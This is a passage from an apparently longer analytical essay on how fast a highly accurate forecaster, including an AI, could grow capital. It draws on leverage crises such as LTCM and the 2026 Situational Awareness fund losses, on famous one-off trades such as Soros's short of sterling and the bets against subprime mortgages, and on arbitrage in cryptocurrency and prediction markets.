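Nobody doubts that the company will be worth $100 million, so the danger comes from the noise traders' mood. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) that this risk alone can deter arbitrageurs and leave prices far from value. In their model, noise traders can even earn higher average returns than arbitrageurs, as a reward for bearing risk that they create. A forecaster who must sell before the price corrects therefore has to predict other people's mistakes as well as the asset's value.

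### Margin calls

A machine that traded only its own money would have no investors who could withdraw their funds. But if it borrowed, it would have lenders, and Shleifer and Vishny point out that lenders usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral is worth little more than the debt. A lender's demand for more collateral is called a margin call.

Suppose a fund invests $10 billion of its own money and $30 billion of borrowed money, and its lenders allow positions of up to four times its capital. If prices fall 10%, the positions are worth $36 billion and the fund's capital is $6 billion. It may now hold only $24 billion of shares, so it has to sell $12 billion, a third of what it owns. With leverage of two, the same fall would force it to sell only a ninth. The sales push prices down further, which can lead to another margin call.

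Other traders could stop this spiral by buying. Shleifer and Vishny doubted that many would, because those who understand a market have usually invested already and outsiders do not know enough to step in.

### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether, who had run bond trading at Salomon Brothers, opened the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics for work on pricing options, and Victor Haghani, who later ran the crystal-ball experiment at Elm Wealth. After fees, the fund made 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it could not find enough good trades, so it returned $2.7 billion to investors and kept about $4.7 billion.

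Most of LTCM's trades were bets on convergence. It bought the cheaper of two similar assets, sold the more expensive one short and waited for the price gap to close. For example, it bought Shell shares and shorted Royal Dutch. The two were separate companies that split their combined profits 60:40, but Royal Dutch shares cost 8% to 10% more than this split justified. LTCM also bet that interest rates on swaps, which are contracts between banks, would move closer to those on government bonds. Another large trade was selling long-dated options on share indexes, which would make money if shares were less volatile than the option prices implied.

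These gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily. With $4.7 billion of capital, it held about $125 billion of assets, more than 25 times its capital. It also held derivatives on more than $1 trillion of assets, though many of these offset one another. A fund that puts 25 times its capital into a 1% price gap makes 25% on its capital when the gap closes. But if the gap first widens to 3%, the fund loses half its capital, and at 5% it loses all of it.

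On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on some of its debt. Investors worldwide sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest ones, which widened nearly all the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow. The fund lost $553 million on 21 August alone and 44% of its capital over the month. It had $2.3 billion of capital left and about the same assets, so its leverage rose above 50 to 1.

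LTCM's success had also led banks to copy its trades, though some had found them independently. Salomon Brothers had begun closing a similar portfolio in July. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 2003 that these firms had together built a "superportfolio", so that when some of them sold, the rest lost money and had to sell too. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors to report the losses and ask for more capital. The letter leaked within hours, and traders across Wall Street then knew that LTCM might have to sell.

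Three weeks later the fund had roughly half a billion dollars left. On the morning of 23 September, Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG offered the owners $250 million for the fund, which had been worth $4.7 billion nine months earlier, but the deal fell through. Later that day, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund, because they feared that a sudden sale of its positions would hurt their own. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the meeting but lent no money.

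### Whether LTCM's forecasts were right

People often describe LTCM as a fund that was right but ran out of time, and some of its trades fit this description. Royal Dutch's premium over Shell had grown to about 22% by the time the fund had to close its position, but the premium later disappeared, and the two companies merged in 2005.

The fund's largest trades are weaker examples, because the forecasts behind them were at best unproven. In *When Genius Failed* (2000), the journalist Roger Lowenstein attributes $1.6 billion of the $4.6 billion loss to swaps and $1.3 billion to options on share indexes. The gap between swap rates and government bond yields narrowed after the crisis, but by 2000 it was wider than it had been in 1998. American shares were about as volatile over the following five years as the options had implied, or slightly more so. The fund lost another $430 million in Russia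 and other emerging markets, where its forecasts were wrong.

The rescuers' results also suggest that not all the gaps closed quickly. The rescuers made about 10% in the first year and had their money back by early 2000. Such a highly leveraged portfolio should have made far more if all the gaps had closed quickly, although the banks were also reducing its size.

### The growth of Situational Awareness

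Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until 2024, when he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay predicting that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. That July he opened a hedge fund of the same name. The fund bought shares in companies that supply data centres with chips, power and computing capacity, and shorted software companies whose products AI might replace.

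Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's judgement that several of the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay have come true, including enormous spending on AI infrastructure and trouble for traditional software firms. Varun gives the returns of Aschenbrenner's fund as 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% in 2026 before the crash. A dollar invested at the start of April 2025 would have grown to almost $19 by then.

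The fund managed just over $1.5 billion in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 it had $45 billion, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, CNBC, 2026). Its returns alone would have turned $1.5 billion into about $13 billion, so most of the other $32 billion must be money that investors added and the gains on it.

The fund also borrowed, and Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) puts its leverage at three to four times. Its bets were concentrated. At the end of June it held about $11 billion of two memory-chip makers, Micron and Sandisk, a quarter of its net assets, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026). In the spring it had cut back options that would have paid off if other chip companies' shares had fallen.

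### July 2026

In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and chip shares had their worst month since 2002. Micron fell 29% and Sandisk 47%. The software shares the fund had sold short rose around 30%, according to The Free Press, so both sides of the portfolio lost money.

Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to sell. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and selling to raise the money pushed prices down further. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run. He tried to sell stakes in private companies, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but that deal fell through.

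Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, the hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded portfolio for more than 10% below its market value. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that Citadel took only the part financed with borrowed money, and that the shares rose later that day once the sale became known. Citadel's Wellington fund was up about 0.45% for July before the purchase and finished the month up 5.9%. Shleifer and Vishny's doubt about outside buyers was therefore only partly right in this case, because a buyer did appear, but only at a steep discount.

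Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year, with no debt and no short positions left. CNBC put the fund's remaining assets at around $10 billion.

These figures aren't quite consistent. A fall from $45 billion to $10 billion is a loss of $35 billion, or 78%, whereas a 67% loss would be $30 billion, the estimate in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). Earlier reports had described a much smaller fund. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026), for example, gave its size as $24 billion. The 25% share of net assets in Micron and Sandisk supports the $45 billion figure, because it implies that the fund had about $44 billion at the end of June.

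The higher estimate tops the list of the largest trading losses in 金融界's *史上最大交易亏损榜刷新* (2026). The list gives LTCM's loss as about $9.5 billion, which is the original loss of roughly $4.6 billion adjusted for inflation. It omits the investment firm Tiger Global, which lost about $40 billion in 2022.

### Jane Street's loss and the fund since July

Jane Street had invested its own money in Situational Awareness, and it lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in a decade. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributed the whole loss to the firm's exposure to the fund. Doherty and colleagues reported the next day that wrong bets on Asian shares had caused part of it. According to an internal memo quoted in 华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, Jane Street lost largely on the same group of trades that had done well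 in the second quarter, which supports Doherty and colleagues' account.

The firm could absorb the loss because it had made so much earlier in the year. It still reduced its risk afterwards, even in strategies unrelated to the loss. Shleifer and Vishny predicted this too, arguing that traders who fear further losses will often sell before anyone forces them to.

Situational Awareness finished the third quarter down 65% after fees but still up 88.5% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. AI shares fell sharply again in October, which these results exclude, so the fund may have ended November with a much smaller gain, or none. Aschenbrenner has promised to focus more on avoiding catastrophic losses but has not changed his view of AI. In his November letter, he still expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according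 to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

The fund could gain 88.5% without most of its investors making money in 2026. It was up 270% by the end of May, so anyone who joined then had lost about half their money by the end of September. Jane Street's stake was roughly flat for the year when the fund was up 80%, which suggests that the firm had added money after prices had risen.

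### Forecasts, borrowing and visible positions

Aschenbrenner's forecast about AI did not fail in July, but forecasting AI is different from forecasting share prices. Data-centre spending can grow as predicted while data-centre suppliers' shares fall, if investors had already paid for even faster growth. It is too early to say whether the shares the fund held were underpriced in June, so part of its loss may have come from misjudging their value.

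The effect of borrowing is easier to estimate. On the morning of the sale to Citadel, Faber reported that the four stocks that had been the fund's largest holdings at the end of March were each down more than 35% in July, although Micron later recovered to finish the month down 29%. A fund that held the four without debt might have lost a little over a third of its money by that morning. Situational Awareness lost two thirds, so leverage roughly doubled the loss. If all its positions had been four times its capital, a 25% fall would have wiped it out, so either the reported leverage applied to only part of the portfolio or the fund sold quickly as prices fell. Borrowing did much more damage at LTCM, whose $4.6 billion loss was less than 4% of its $125 billion of assets.

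Nobody can say precisely how much of the fund's loss came from others seeing its positions. Large American investment managers must publish their holdings each quarter, though Fortune (2026) noted that these filings show only long positions in shares listed in the United States. The filings can appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends, so in July rivals were looking at holdings from the end of March. Those holdings were still revealing because they already included Micron and Sandisk. Admirers had copied the fund by buying the same shares, which helped its returns while prices rose but added sellers when they fell. The jump in prices after the sale to Citadel is some evidence that fear of forced selling had pushed them too low.

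### Whether a better forecaster would borrow less

A forecaster that understood markets as well as it understood AI would know about these dangers. Aschenbrenner, for example, said in a June 2024 interview that the first priority when betting on AI was to avoid being wiped out. But to use more leverage safely, a forecaster would need to know not just that the dangers exist but roughly how far prices could fall before they rose, which depends partly on how other traders respond to its own positions.

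The alternative is to borrow less, which slows growth. Suppose a forecaster finds a share each year that will double by the end of it, pays no interest, and has a lender that requires its capital to stay above 25% of the value of its shares. This is the legal minimum for ordinary customers of American brokers. The more the share might fall along the way, the less the forecaster can borrow at the start:

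| Largest fall it can survive without a margin call | Leverage at the start | Growth in one year | Time from $1 million to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
| 35% | 1.95 | 2.95-fold | 8.5 years |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.6-fold | 9.6 years |
| Any | 1 | 2-fold | 13.3 years |

Preparing for a fall like the one in July 2026 therefore adds about three years. That is a short delay for a forecaster this good, given that a single 25% fall at the highest leverage would leave it with nothing. The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness drew a similar lesson from the crash and told The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". Even the Kelly stake assumes that a trader can reduce its positions smoothly as prices fall, which Situational Awareness could not do.

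Buying options avoids margin calls, because the buyer pays in full at the start. But options expire, and if the price corrects a month later, the forecaster gets nothing.

Other traders are less of a threat to a small forecaster. Nobody would bother to bet against one with $1 million, and it could sell everything within seconds. Heavy borrowing is therefore safer in the early years, when fast growth matters most, and becomes more dangerous as the fortune grows large enough for others to notice. By then the forecaster could profit from other funds' forced sales, as Citadel did, but only if it had kept enough of its own money free.

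## Fortunes made from a single mispricing

Traders usually have to keep their positions small to avoid ruin. A few have found bets that could lose little even when enormous, and some made more than $1 billion from a single bet. These trades are among the best human precedents for an AI that gets rich quickly from a correct forecast.

### The short sale of sterling in 1992

In 1979, members of the European Economic Community set up the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) to keep their currencies within narrow ranges of one another. Britain joined in 1990. Whenever the pound fell to the bottom of its range against the German mark, the Bank of England had to buy pounds at that price. By 1992 this commitment was hard to sustain. Germany kept interest rates high because reunification was raising inflation, while Britain was in recession and many of its homeowners had floating-rate mortgages.

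George Soros's Quantum Fund bet that Britain would stop defending the pound's range in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM). It sold pounds short for marks when the pound was already near the bottom of that range. In *On Working with George Soros, and Breaking the British Pound*, Johnson recalls estimating for Soros that the pound would fall 18% to 20% in a devaluation, while the fund would lose about 1.25% if the ERM held. With those payoffs, the bet makes money on average if the chance of devaluation is above about 6.5%. If the chance was 50%, the Kelly rule would allow a position 37 times the fund's capital, provided the loss could not exceed 1.25%.

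Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the fund, had sold $1.5 billion of pounds in August. Druckenmiller (2015) said in a talk that he told Soros in September he would raise the position to 100% of the fund. Soros called the plan ridiculous and wanted 200%, because such a chance came only about once in 20 years. They did not manage to sell the full $15 billion Soros wanted. Jaffe and Machan (1992), in *How the market overwhelmed the central banks*, put the short position at about $7 billion, while Fung, Hsieh and Tsatsaronis (1999), in *Do Hedge Funds Disrupt Emerging Markets?*, give the widely reported figure of $10 billion.

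On the evening of 15 September, news agencies reported that Helmut Schlesinger, the head of Germany's central bank, would not rule out more pressure on European currencies. The next day the Bank of England spent $22 billion buying pounds, and the government announced two increases in interest rates. That evening Britain left the ERM. In *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, Naef puts the country's net loss at about $4.9 billion.

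The pound soon fell 10%, so a $10 billion bet against it would have earned $1 billion. Soros's funds made $1.5 billion that month, counting their bets on other currencies, shares and bonds, according to Jaffe and Machan.

Selling $10 billion worth of pounds would normally push the price down, but the Bank of England kept paying the same price because it had promised to. In Kyle's model, λ, the price impact per unit traded, was in effect zero.

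The promise also protected Soros from competition, because traders with the same forecast could all sell at the fixed price without driving it down. The funds of Bruce Kovner and Paul Tudor Jones made an estimated $300 million and $250 million, and seven large American banks together made over $800 million more than usual from currencies that quarter.

### Subprime mortgages in 2007

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit. Banks pooled thousands of them into bonds and divided each pool into slices, the riskiest of which took the first losses. Lewis (2010) recounts in *Betting on the Blind Side* that Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager in California, spotted the bubble in these bonds in 2004. The obvious trade was to short the riskiest slices, but they were too hard to borrow.

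Burry instead persuaded investment banks to sell him credit default swaps on the bonds, according to WAMC's *How a few made millions betting against the market* (2010). A credit default swap is a form of insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The buyer doesn't need to own the debt, so the swap can be used to bet against it.

Living Economics puts the premium on the riskiest slices at about $1 a year per $100 insured. If a slice becomes worthless after three years, the buyer has paid $3 and receives $100, so the bet is worthwhile if the chance of such a collapse is above about 3%.

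John Paulson, a fund manager in New York, made the most money from betting on a collapse in American house prices. His colleague Paolo Pellegrini had calculated that prices would have to fall almost 40% to return to their long-term trend, according to an account by Zuckerman that Isegoria reproduces. Paulson started two funds in mid-2006 to make the bet, and one of them gained 590% in 2007, according to NYU Stern. Trusted Insight reports that he bet against about $25 billion of securities and made $15 billion. At a premium of 1%, insurance on those securities would cost $250 million a year, a sixtieth of the profit.

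Paulson personally made $3.7 billion in 2007, according to The Independent's *The man who bet on the credit crisis* (2008). His firm's assets grew from $6 billion to $28 billion that year. If the $15 billion profit all came in 2007, around $7 billion of the increase must have been new money from clients who arrived after most of the gain.

Many banks and investors kept selling this insurance cheaply because they were confident in housing, not because they had promised a fixed price, as the Bank of England had for pounds. Some sold it through synthetic CDOs, investments that collected premiums from credit default swaps instead of payments from homeowners. The FCIC, the American commission that investigated the crisis, found that synthetic CDOs made it easier to bet for or against the housing market. Because a swap does not require a new mortgage, the number of mortgages did not limit how much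 traders could bet.

The main difficulty was waiting for the debt to fail. A fund that buys insurance on debt worth three times its capital, at 1% a year, loses 3% of its capital every year until then. Druckenmiller had also worked out by mid-2005 that housing would collapse, but he was early and had poor returns in 2006. Many of Burry's clients lost patience and tried to withdraw their money. He refused to release the part tied up in the swaps, which made them furious but saved him from selling too soon. His clients eventually made more than $700 million, and he made about $100 million.

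### Two quick gains in 2020

In February 2020 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman expected the coronavirus to shut down Western economies, and his firm bought credit default swaps on indexes of corporate debt. According to Pershing Square (2020), it paid $27 million in premiums and commissions and sold the swaps in March for $2.6 billion, 96 times what it had paid.

This ratio makes the bet look safer than it was. GuruFocus' *Bill Ackman's Pershing Square Releases Another Letter to Investors* (2020) reproduces Ackman's explanation that the main premium was about 0.5% a year when he bought and 1.4% when he began to sell. If the contracts had five years to run, each was then worth about 4.5% of the debt it insured, because a new buyer would have to pay 0.9% more every year for the same protection. The swaps reached a value of $2.75 billion, so they must have insured roughly $60 billion of debt.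 Insuring that much at 0.5% costs $300 million a year, so the $27 million covered only about a month. If the market premium had fallen to 0.4% instead, Ackman would have lost about $300 million. He thought this unlikely because premiums were already close to their all-time low.

Ackman wanted to sell the whole position when it peaked on 12 March, but it was so large that selling it took until 23 March. He put nearly all the gains into shares while they were cheap. His overall return was good but far from 96-fold, because the shares he already owned had lost value in the crash. Pershing Square Holdings' *Letter to Shareholders Excerpted from the 2020 Semiannual Financial Statement* (2020) reports that the main fund gained 28.9% in the first half of the year, when the S&P 500 lost 3.1%.

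Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, made a similar bet with personal savings. On 10 February 2020, Dai put about 10% of a portfolio into S&P 500 put options that expired in April. The options lost around 40% in the first week as shares kept rising, then climbed to between 30 and 50 times their cost before expiring worthless. Dai sold some along the way and made about ten times the stake, roughly doubling the portfolio.

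Dai then traded nearly full time for a couple of years. By February 2026 the portfolio was worth about nine times its original value, compared with 2.3-fold growth for the S&P 500 over the six years. The portfolio had therefore grown about 4.5-fold after the first doubling. These figures are rough, and Dai says luck is hard to rule out. Even as a private investor, Dai found that beating the market became much harder as the portfolio grew, because trades in smaller companies began to move share prices.

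### What made such large gains possible

In all these trades, the possible gain was much larger than the likely loss. An event also made each trade pay off before it became too expensive to hold: Britain left the ERM, homeowners defaulted, and governments closed their economies. An investor who only thinks that shares are too expensive may have to wait a decade for such an event.

To make billions, the trader also needs a counterparty that will keep trading at the wrong price. The Bank of England is the best example, and the sellers of mortgage insurance are a fairly good one. The sellers in Ackman's case had made no commitment to keep trading at that price, but the corporate credit market was large enough for him to build his position in about ten days.

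Such opportunities are rare. Besides sterling, subprime and the pandemic, two more came when other currency pegs broke in the 1990s. Mexico's peso fell 34.6% on one day in December 1994, and Thailand's baht fell 23% in July 1997. Fung and colleagues report that market participants told the International Monetary Fund that hedge funds had sold about $7 billion of baht, so the funds might have made $1.6 billion between them. That makes five opportunities in the 34 years since 1992, or about one every seven years. The true number is higher, since this list includes only famous cases and counts the several currencies that fell in 1992 as one.

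World household wealth was very roughly $75 trillion in 1992, $200 trillion in 2007 and $400 trillion in 2020. The winners' shares of it were tiny:

| Trade | Profit | Share of world household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Soros's funds, 1992 | $1–1.5 billion | 0.001–0.002% |
| Paulson's firm, subprime | $15 billion | 0.008% |
| Burry and his clients, subprime | $0.8 billion | 0.0004% |
| Ackman's funds, 2020 | $2.6 billion | 0.0007% |

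To gain 1% of the world's wealth in 2007, a trader would have needed more than 130 trades as profitable as Paulson's.

### Similar bets that lost

These traders are famous because they won. Suppose 100 funds each make one bet a year that has a 2% chance of returning 50 times its cost. The bets earn nothing on average, yet over 30 years about 60 of them would pay off.

The bet that had worked against sterling failed when traders tried it on the French franc the following week. Between 17 and 25 September 1992 the Banque de France spent $35 billion defending the franc, 50% more than the Bank of England had spent on the pound. France stayed in the ERM, and over the next 23 trading days its central bank bought back the same amount of foreign currency at a profit of more than a billion francs. Those who had sold francs to it therefore lost money as a group.

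Even the pound might have stayed in the ERM. Naef found little unusual pressure on it until the day before the crisis, and his statistical model suggests that Britain would not have left at that point without Schlesinger's remarks, though he warns that such estimates are uncertain. Soros did not need to be sure the pound would fall, because he had little to lose if it held.

The winners' other trades are further evidence that they could not reliably spot mispricings. Soros lost $800 million in the 1987 crash, according to the Mail & Guardian. His fund lost $600 million in early 1994 when the dollar fell against the yen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Capitalist for All Seasons Carefully Seeds Russia With Aid*. In early 1999 Druckenmiller bet $200 million against internet shares and lost $600 million within weeks. A year later, he bought $6 billion of technology shares almost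 exactly at their peak and lost $3 billion. One of Paulson's main funds lost about half its value in 2011. Burry kept warning of another crash for years, according to Fortune (2022).

### How a better forecaster might do

A superhuman forecaster could waste much less money on false alarms. Suppose a contract costs $1 and pays $50 if a rare event happens. Of the contracts they choose, 5% pay off for a good human trader and 25% for a better forecaster. If both use Kelly stakes, the human's capital grows by 1.6% per bet and the forecaster's by 54%. To turn $1 million into $10 billion, the human needs about 570 bets and the forecaster about 21. At ten independent bets a year, that would take the human 57 years and the forecaster about two.

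The forecaster could also find opportunities that people missed. Soros's fund barely gained when the peso collapsed, although its managers had made a fortune from the same kind of event two years earlier. Better timing would help too, because a forecaster that knew when mortgages would start to fail could avoid paying years of premiums.

Small traders have already multiplied their capital quickly this way. Charles Ledley and Jamie Mai, who later bet against subprime mortgages, started with just over $100,000 and soon made more than $15 million by betting on events that others thought extremely unlikely, according to WAMC. A machine that did the same would have enough capital for much larger trades.

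Making such a fortune would then depend on finding counterparties large enough to lose billions. Better forecasting does not create more fixed exchange rates or more banks that are wrong about housing. A rich forecaster could try to break a currency peg by selling heavily, but Fung and colleagues estimate that hedge funds' $11.7 billion of sterling sales were small beside the roughly $300 billion that other investors had bet on European currencies staying together. Much of the pressure on the peg came from those investors rushing to get out.

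The losers must also be able to pay. Banks and insurers lost hundreds of billions of dollars on American mortgages, so a forecaster with more capital and better information might have made several times as much as Paulson. But the insurer AIG, one of the largest sellers of credit default swaps, could not pay what it owed in September 2008 and survived only because the American government committed up to $182 billion to it. A forecaster that had bought many more swaps would have had to predict which sellers would fail and which ones governments would rescue.

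## Fast gains in cryptocurrency and prediction markets

A forecaster with little money can start in young markets, where prices contain larger errors but traders can put only a little money into exploiting each one. Cryptocurrency and prediction markets are the best recent examples. A forecaster starting there does not need a central bank or a large insurer on the other side of its trades.

### Why bitcoin had several prices at once

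A cryptocurrency is a digital asset whose owners record their transactions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People trade bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, on dozens of separate exchanges, and in 2017 little kept their prices in line. American rules require a stockbroker to fill an order at the best price available on any exchange, but no such rule covered bitcoin. A trader who wanted to profit from the price gaps needed an account and money on each exchange. A bitcoin payment could take an hour to settle, and a bank transfer abroad could take days. Fear of hacking and theft may also have kept many professionals away.

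Makarov and Schoar (2019), in *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets*, studied prices on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. Over five-minute periods, price changes on different exchanges had an average correlation of only 0.57. In share markets, correlations between exchanges are similarly weak only over milliseconds.

Gaps within a country averaged no more than about 1%, but gaps between countries were much larger:

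| Region | Average price above the American one, December 2017 to early February 2018 | Possible arbitrage profit, November 2017 to February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | More than 15% | $1,275 million |
| Japan | About 10% | $675 million |
| Europe | About 3% | $25 million |

To estimate the profits, Makarov and Schoar looked at every second in which two regions' prices differed by more than 2%. They matched the bitcoin that people were selling in the cheaper region with what others were buying in the more expensive one, and multiplied the matched amount by the price difference. For Korea and Japan, they scaled up the result to cover exchanges with incomplete data. The method uses only actual trades, so it does not require a guess about price impact. But it assumes that an arbitrageur could have replaced the actual buyers and sellers and transferred the proceeds back from the more expensive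 region.

The main obstacle to profiting from the price gaps was bringing the money home. Korean residents who wanted to move more than $50,000 out of the country in a year had to justify it to the authorities. Makarov and Schoar found good evidence that such controls caused the gaps. Traders could send bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency, across the border freely, but they could not do the same with won. While bitcoin's dollar price was more than 20% higher in Korea than in the United States, the price of ether in bitcoin differed by only 3% on average between the two countries.

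Slow transfers also limit compounding. If the price gap stayed at 10%, a trader who could buy in America, sell in Japan and return the money every day would have 17 times as much after 30 days. If each round trip took a week, the trader would complete four in that time and gain only 46%.

### What Alameda Research made

Sam Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017 and founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, to exploit these gaps. (A jury later convicted him of defrauding customers of FTX, the exchange he founded next.) At Jane Street he had looked for price differences as small as a hundredth of a percentage point, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Risky Japan Trade Seeded a Crypto Empire* (2023). The gap for bitcoin in Japan was about 1,000 times as large, because Japanese regulations and banking laws made the trade nearly impossible. The gap in Korea was 30%, but won were hard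 to convert back into dollars, according to *127 Minutes With… Sam Bankman-Fried* (Wallace, 2021).

Bankman-Fried claimed that Alameda made as much as $1 million a day from such gaps, according to FXStreet (2024). But The Daily Hodl (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Alameda made between $10 million and $30 million in total from the Japanese trade before the gap closed in 2018. That is 10 to 30 days' profit at $1 million a day, and less than 5% of what Makarov and Schoar thought possible in Japan.

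Alameda then lost money when its trading algorithm mispredicted price moves. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried Lost Half a Million Dollars Every Day After Alameda Launched* (2023) takes the figure in its title from *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's biography of Bankman-Fried. The firm was therefore much better at moving money across borders than at forecasting.

Anyone with an internet connection could see the price gap, so a superhuman forecaster would have had no advantage in finding it. The difficult part was persuading banks to move the money. In March 2024, six years after the period Makarov and Schoar studied, bitcoin again cost about 10% more in Korea, which FXStreet attributes to the same capital controls.

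### Paying to go first on a blockchain

A decentralized exchange is a program on a blockchain, such as Ethereum, that lets people trade without handing their coins to a company. A trader can buy a coin on one of these exchanges and sell it on another in a single transaction. If the sale fails, the blockchain also cancels the purchase, and the trader loses only a fee.

A trader on a blockchain has to announce a trade before it happens. In the basic system, a new transaction waits in a public queue until one of the computers that run the blockchain adds it to the next block, a batch of transactions in a fixed order. Rivals can read the waiting transaction, submit the same trade and offer a higher fee to go first. Whoever orders the block can accept the highest fee or make the trade themselves. Researchers call the money that can be made by choosing the order "maximal extractable value".

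*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes a bidding war in November 2018. Someone had apparently mistyped a price by a factor of ten, and trading on the mistake was worth about $267. Two automated traders sent a total of 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winner paid a fee of only $5 because the next block happened to include a bid from the fifth second. The fees offered in the final bids were higher than the revenue from the trade.

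Such trades had brought in at least $6 million by the time of the study. The median winner kept 65% of the revenue after fees, partly because most opportunities attracted only one trader. But competition could arrive quickly. In 2017 Daian and colleagues had tested their own trading program and estimated it could make $2,500 a day. After they published their findings, other programs soon outcompeted it.

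More of the money now goes to those who order the transactions. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimate that 19 major traders took in $233.8 million from August 2023 to March 2025 through arbitrage between decentralized exchanges on Ethereum and ordinary ones such as Binance. This was about ten cents for every $100 traded. The traders paid about $144 million of this, or 61%, to block builders, the firms that now assemble most blocks. Traders usually send these orders to builders privately, but they still have to outbid rivals who have noticed the same price gap.

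The 61% partly reflects payments within the same business. SCP, the trader with the second-highest revenue, paid out 81% of it, mostly to a builder it is integrated with. But builders must also bid for the right to have their block added to the chain. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026), a simulation study, notes that those who sell this right typically capture nearly all of the block's value. On Polygon, a smaller blockchain, the operators who add blocks receive more than 75% of the extracted value, according to *Unpacking Maximum Extractable Value on Polygon* (2025).

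Competition has also driven out most of the traders. Wu and colleagues counted 23 major ones at first and 11 by early 2025, when the top three took around 90% of the revenue. Arbitrage entirely on Ethereum had brought in a similar total since September 2022. Together, the two kinds of arbitrage bring in roughly $230 million a year before payments to builders, which is about what Jane Street made from trading every day and a half in 2025.

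### From $35 to $2 million on Kalshi

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best known. Betting on these markets directly rewards better forecasts, unlike arbitrage between bitcoin exchanges.

In summer 2026 the writer Scott Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the founder of an AI forecasting company told him its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is a 57,000-fold increase, or about 5.3% a day. A bettor staking the Kelly fraction could grow their money that fast by making about ten independent even-money bets a day, each with a 55% chance of winning. Alexander points out that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so the claim is plausible.

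Luck is a possible explanation but not the most likely one. Someone betting with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever stakes they choose. If a million people tried, at most about 17 would succeed on average. But the founder's system has also done well in forecasting contests, which a lucky gambler would be unlikely to do.

Alexander asked whether the system could repeat its 57,000-fold gain over another seven months, which would turn $2 million into $114 billion, nearly three times Jane Street's trading revenue for 2025. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

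Alexander also notes that a person who finds a mispriced market can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Suppose an AI finds 300 such markets a week, bets $3,000 on each and has an edge of 10%. It makes $90,000 a week, or $4.7 million a year, which is very fast growth for an account with $1 million but less than 0.5% a year for one with $1 billion. The account's growth therefore becomes linear, as described earlier for a trader at capacity, while the account is still tiny by the standards of finance.

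### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Traders can profit from some pricing errors in prediction markets without making a forecast. If a contract that pays $1 when a team wins costs 55 cents, and one that pays $1 when it does not win costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and be sure to receive $1.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) examined about 17,200 yes-or-no questions on Polymarket from April 2024 to April 2025. The winning side of each question pays $1, so a trader who buys both sides for less than $1 in total profits whatever the outcome. In 41% of the questions, the two sides together cost noticeably less than $1 at least once. In the most extreme case, a trader bought both sides for under two cents each and made $58,983.

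Users made about $39.6 million in total from arbitrage during the year. Around $10.6 million came from trading the two sides of a single question, and $29 million from markets with several possible outcomes, such as an election with many candidates. The most successful account made $2.0 million, about as much as the AI on Kalshi, from 4,049 transactions.

The true arbitrage profit may be lower, because Saguillo and colleagues treat purchases within about an hour of each other as one trade. A bettor who bought one side, saw the price move and then bought the other would count as an arbitrageur, even though that bettor took a risk and happened to win.

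The researchers also used a language model to look for markets that were logically connected, such as one on who would win the presidency and another on the margin of victory. They found 13 connected pairs about the 2024 American election, and traders had made only about $95,000 from them. The search was narrow, so a better reasoner might find many more connections. But the opportunities in these pairs mostly appeared when little money was available to trade, and the maximum profit from each averaged around $100.

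### How small these markets are

Polymarket's trading on the whole 2024 American election was worth about as much as one day's trading in Netflix shares a few years earlier:

| Market | Approximate amount traded |
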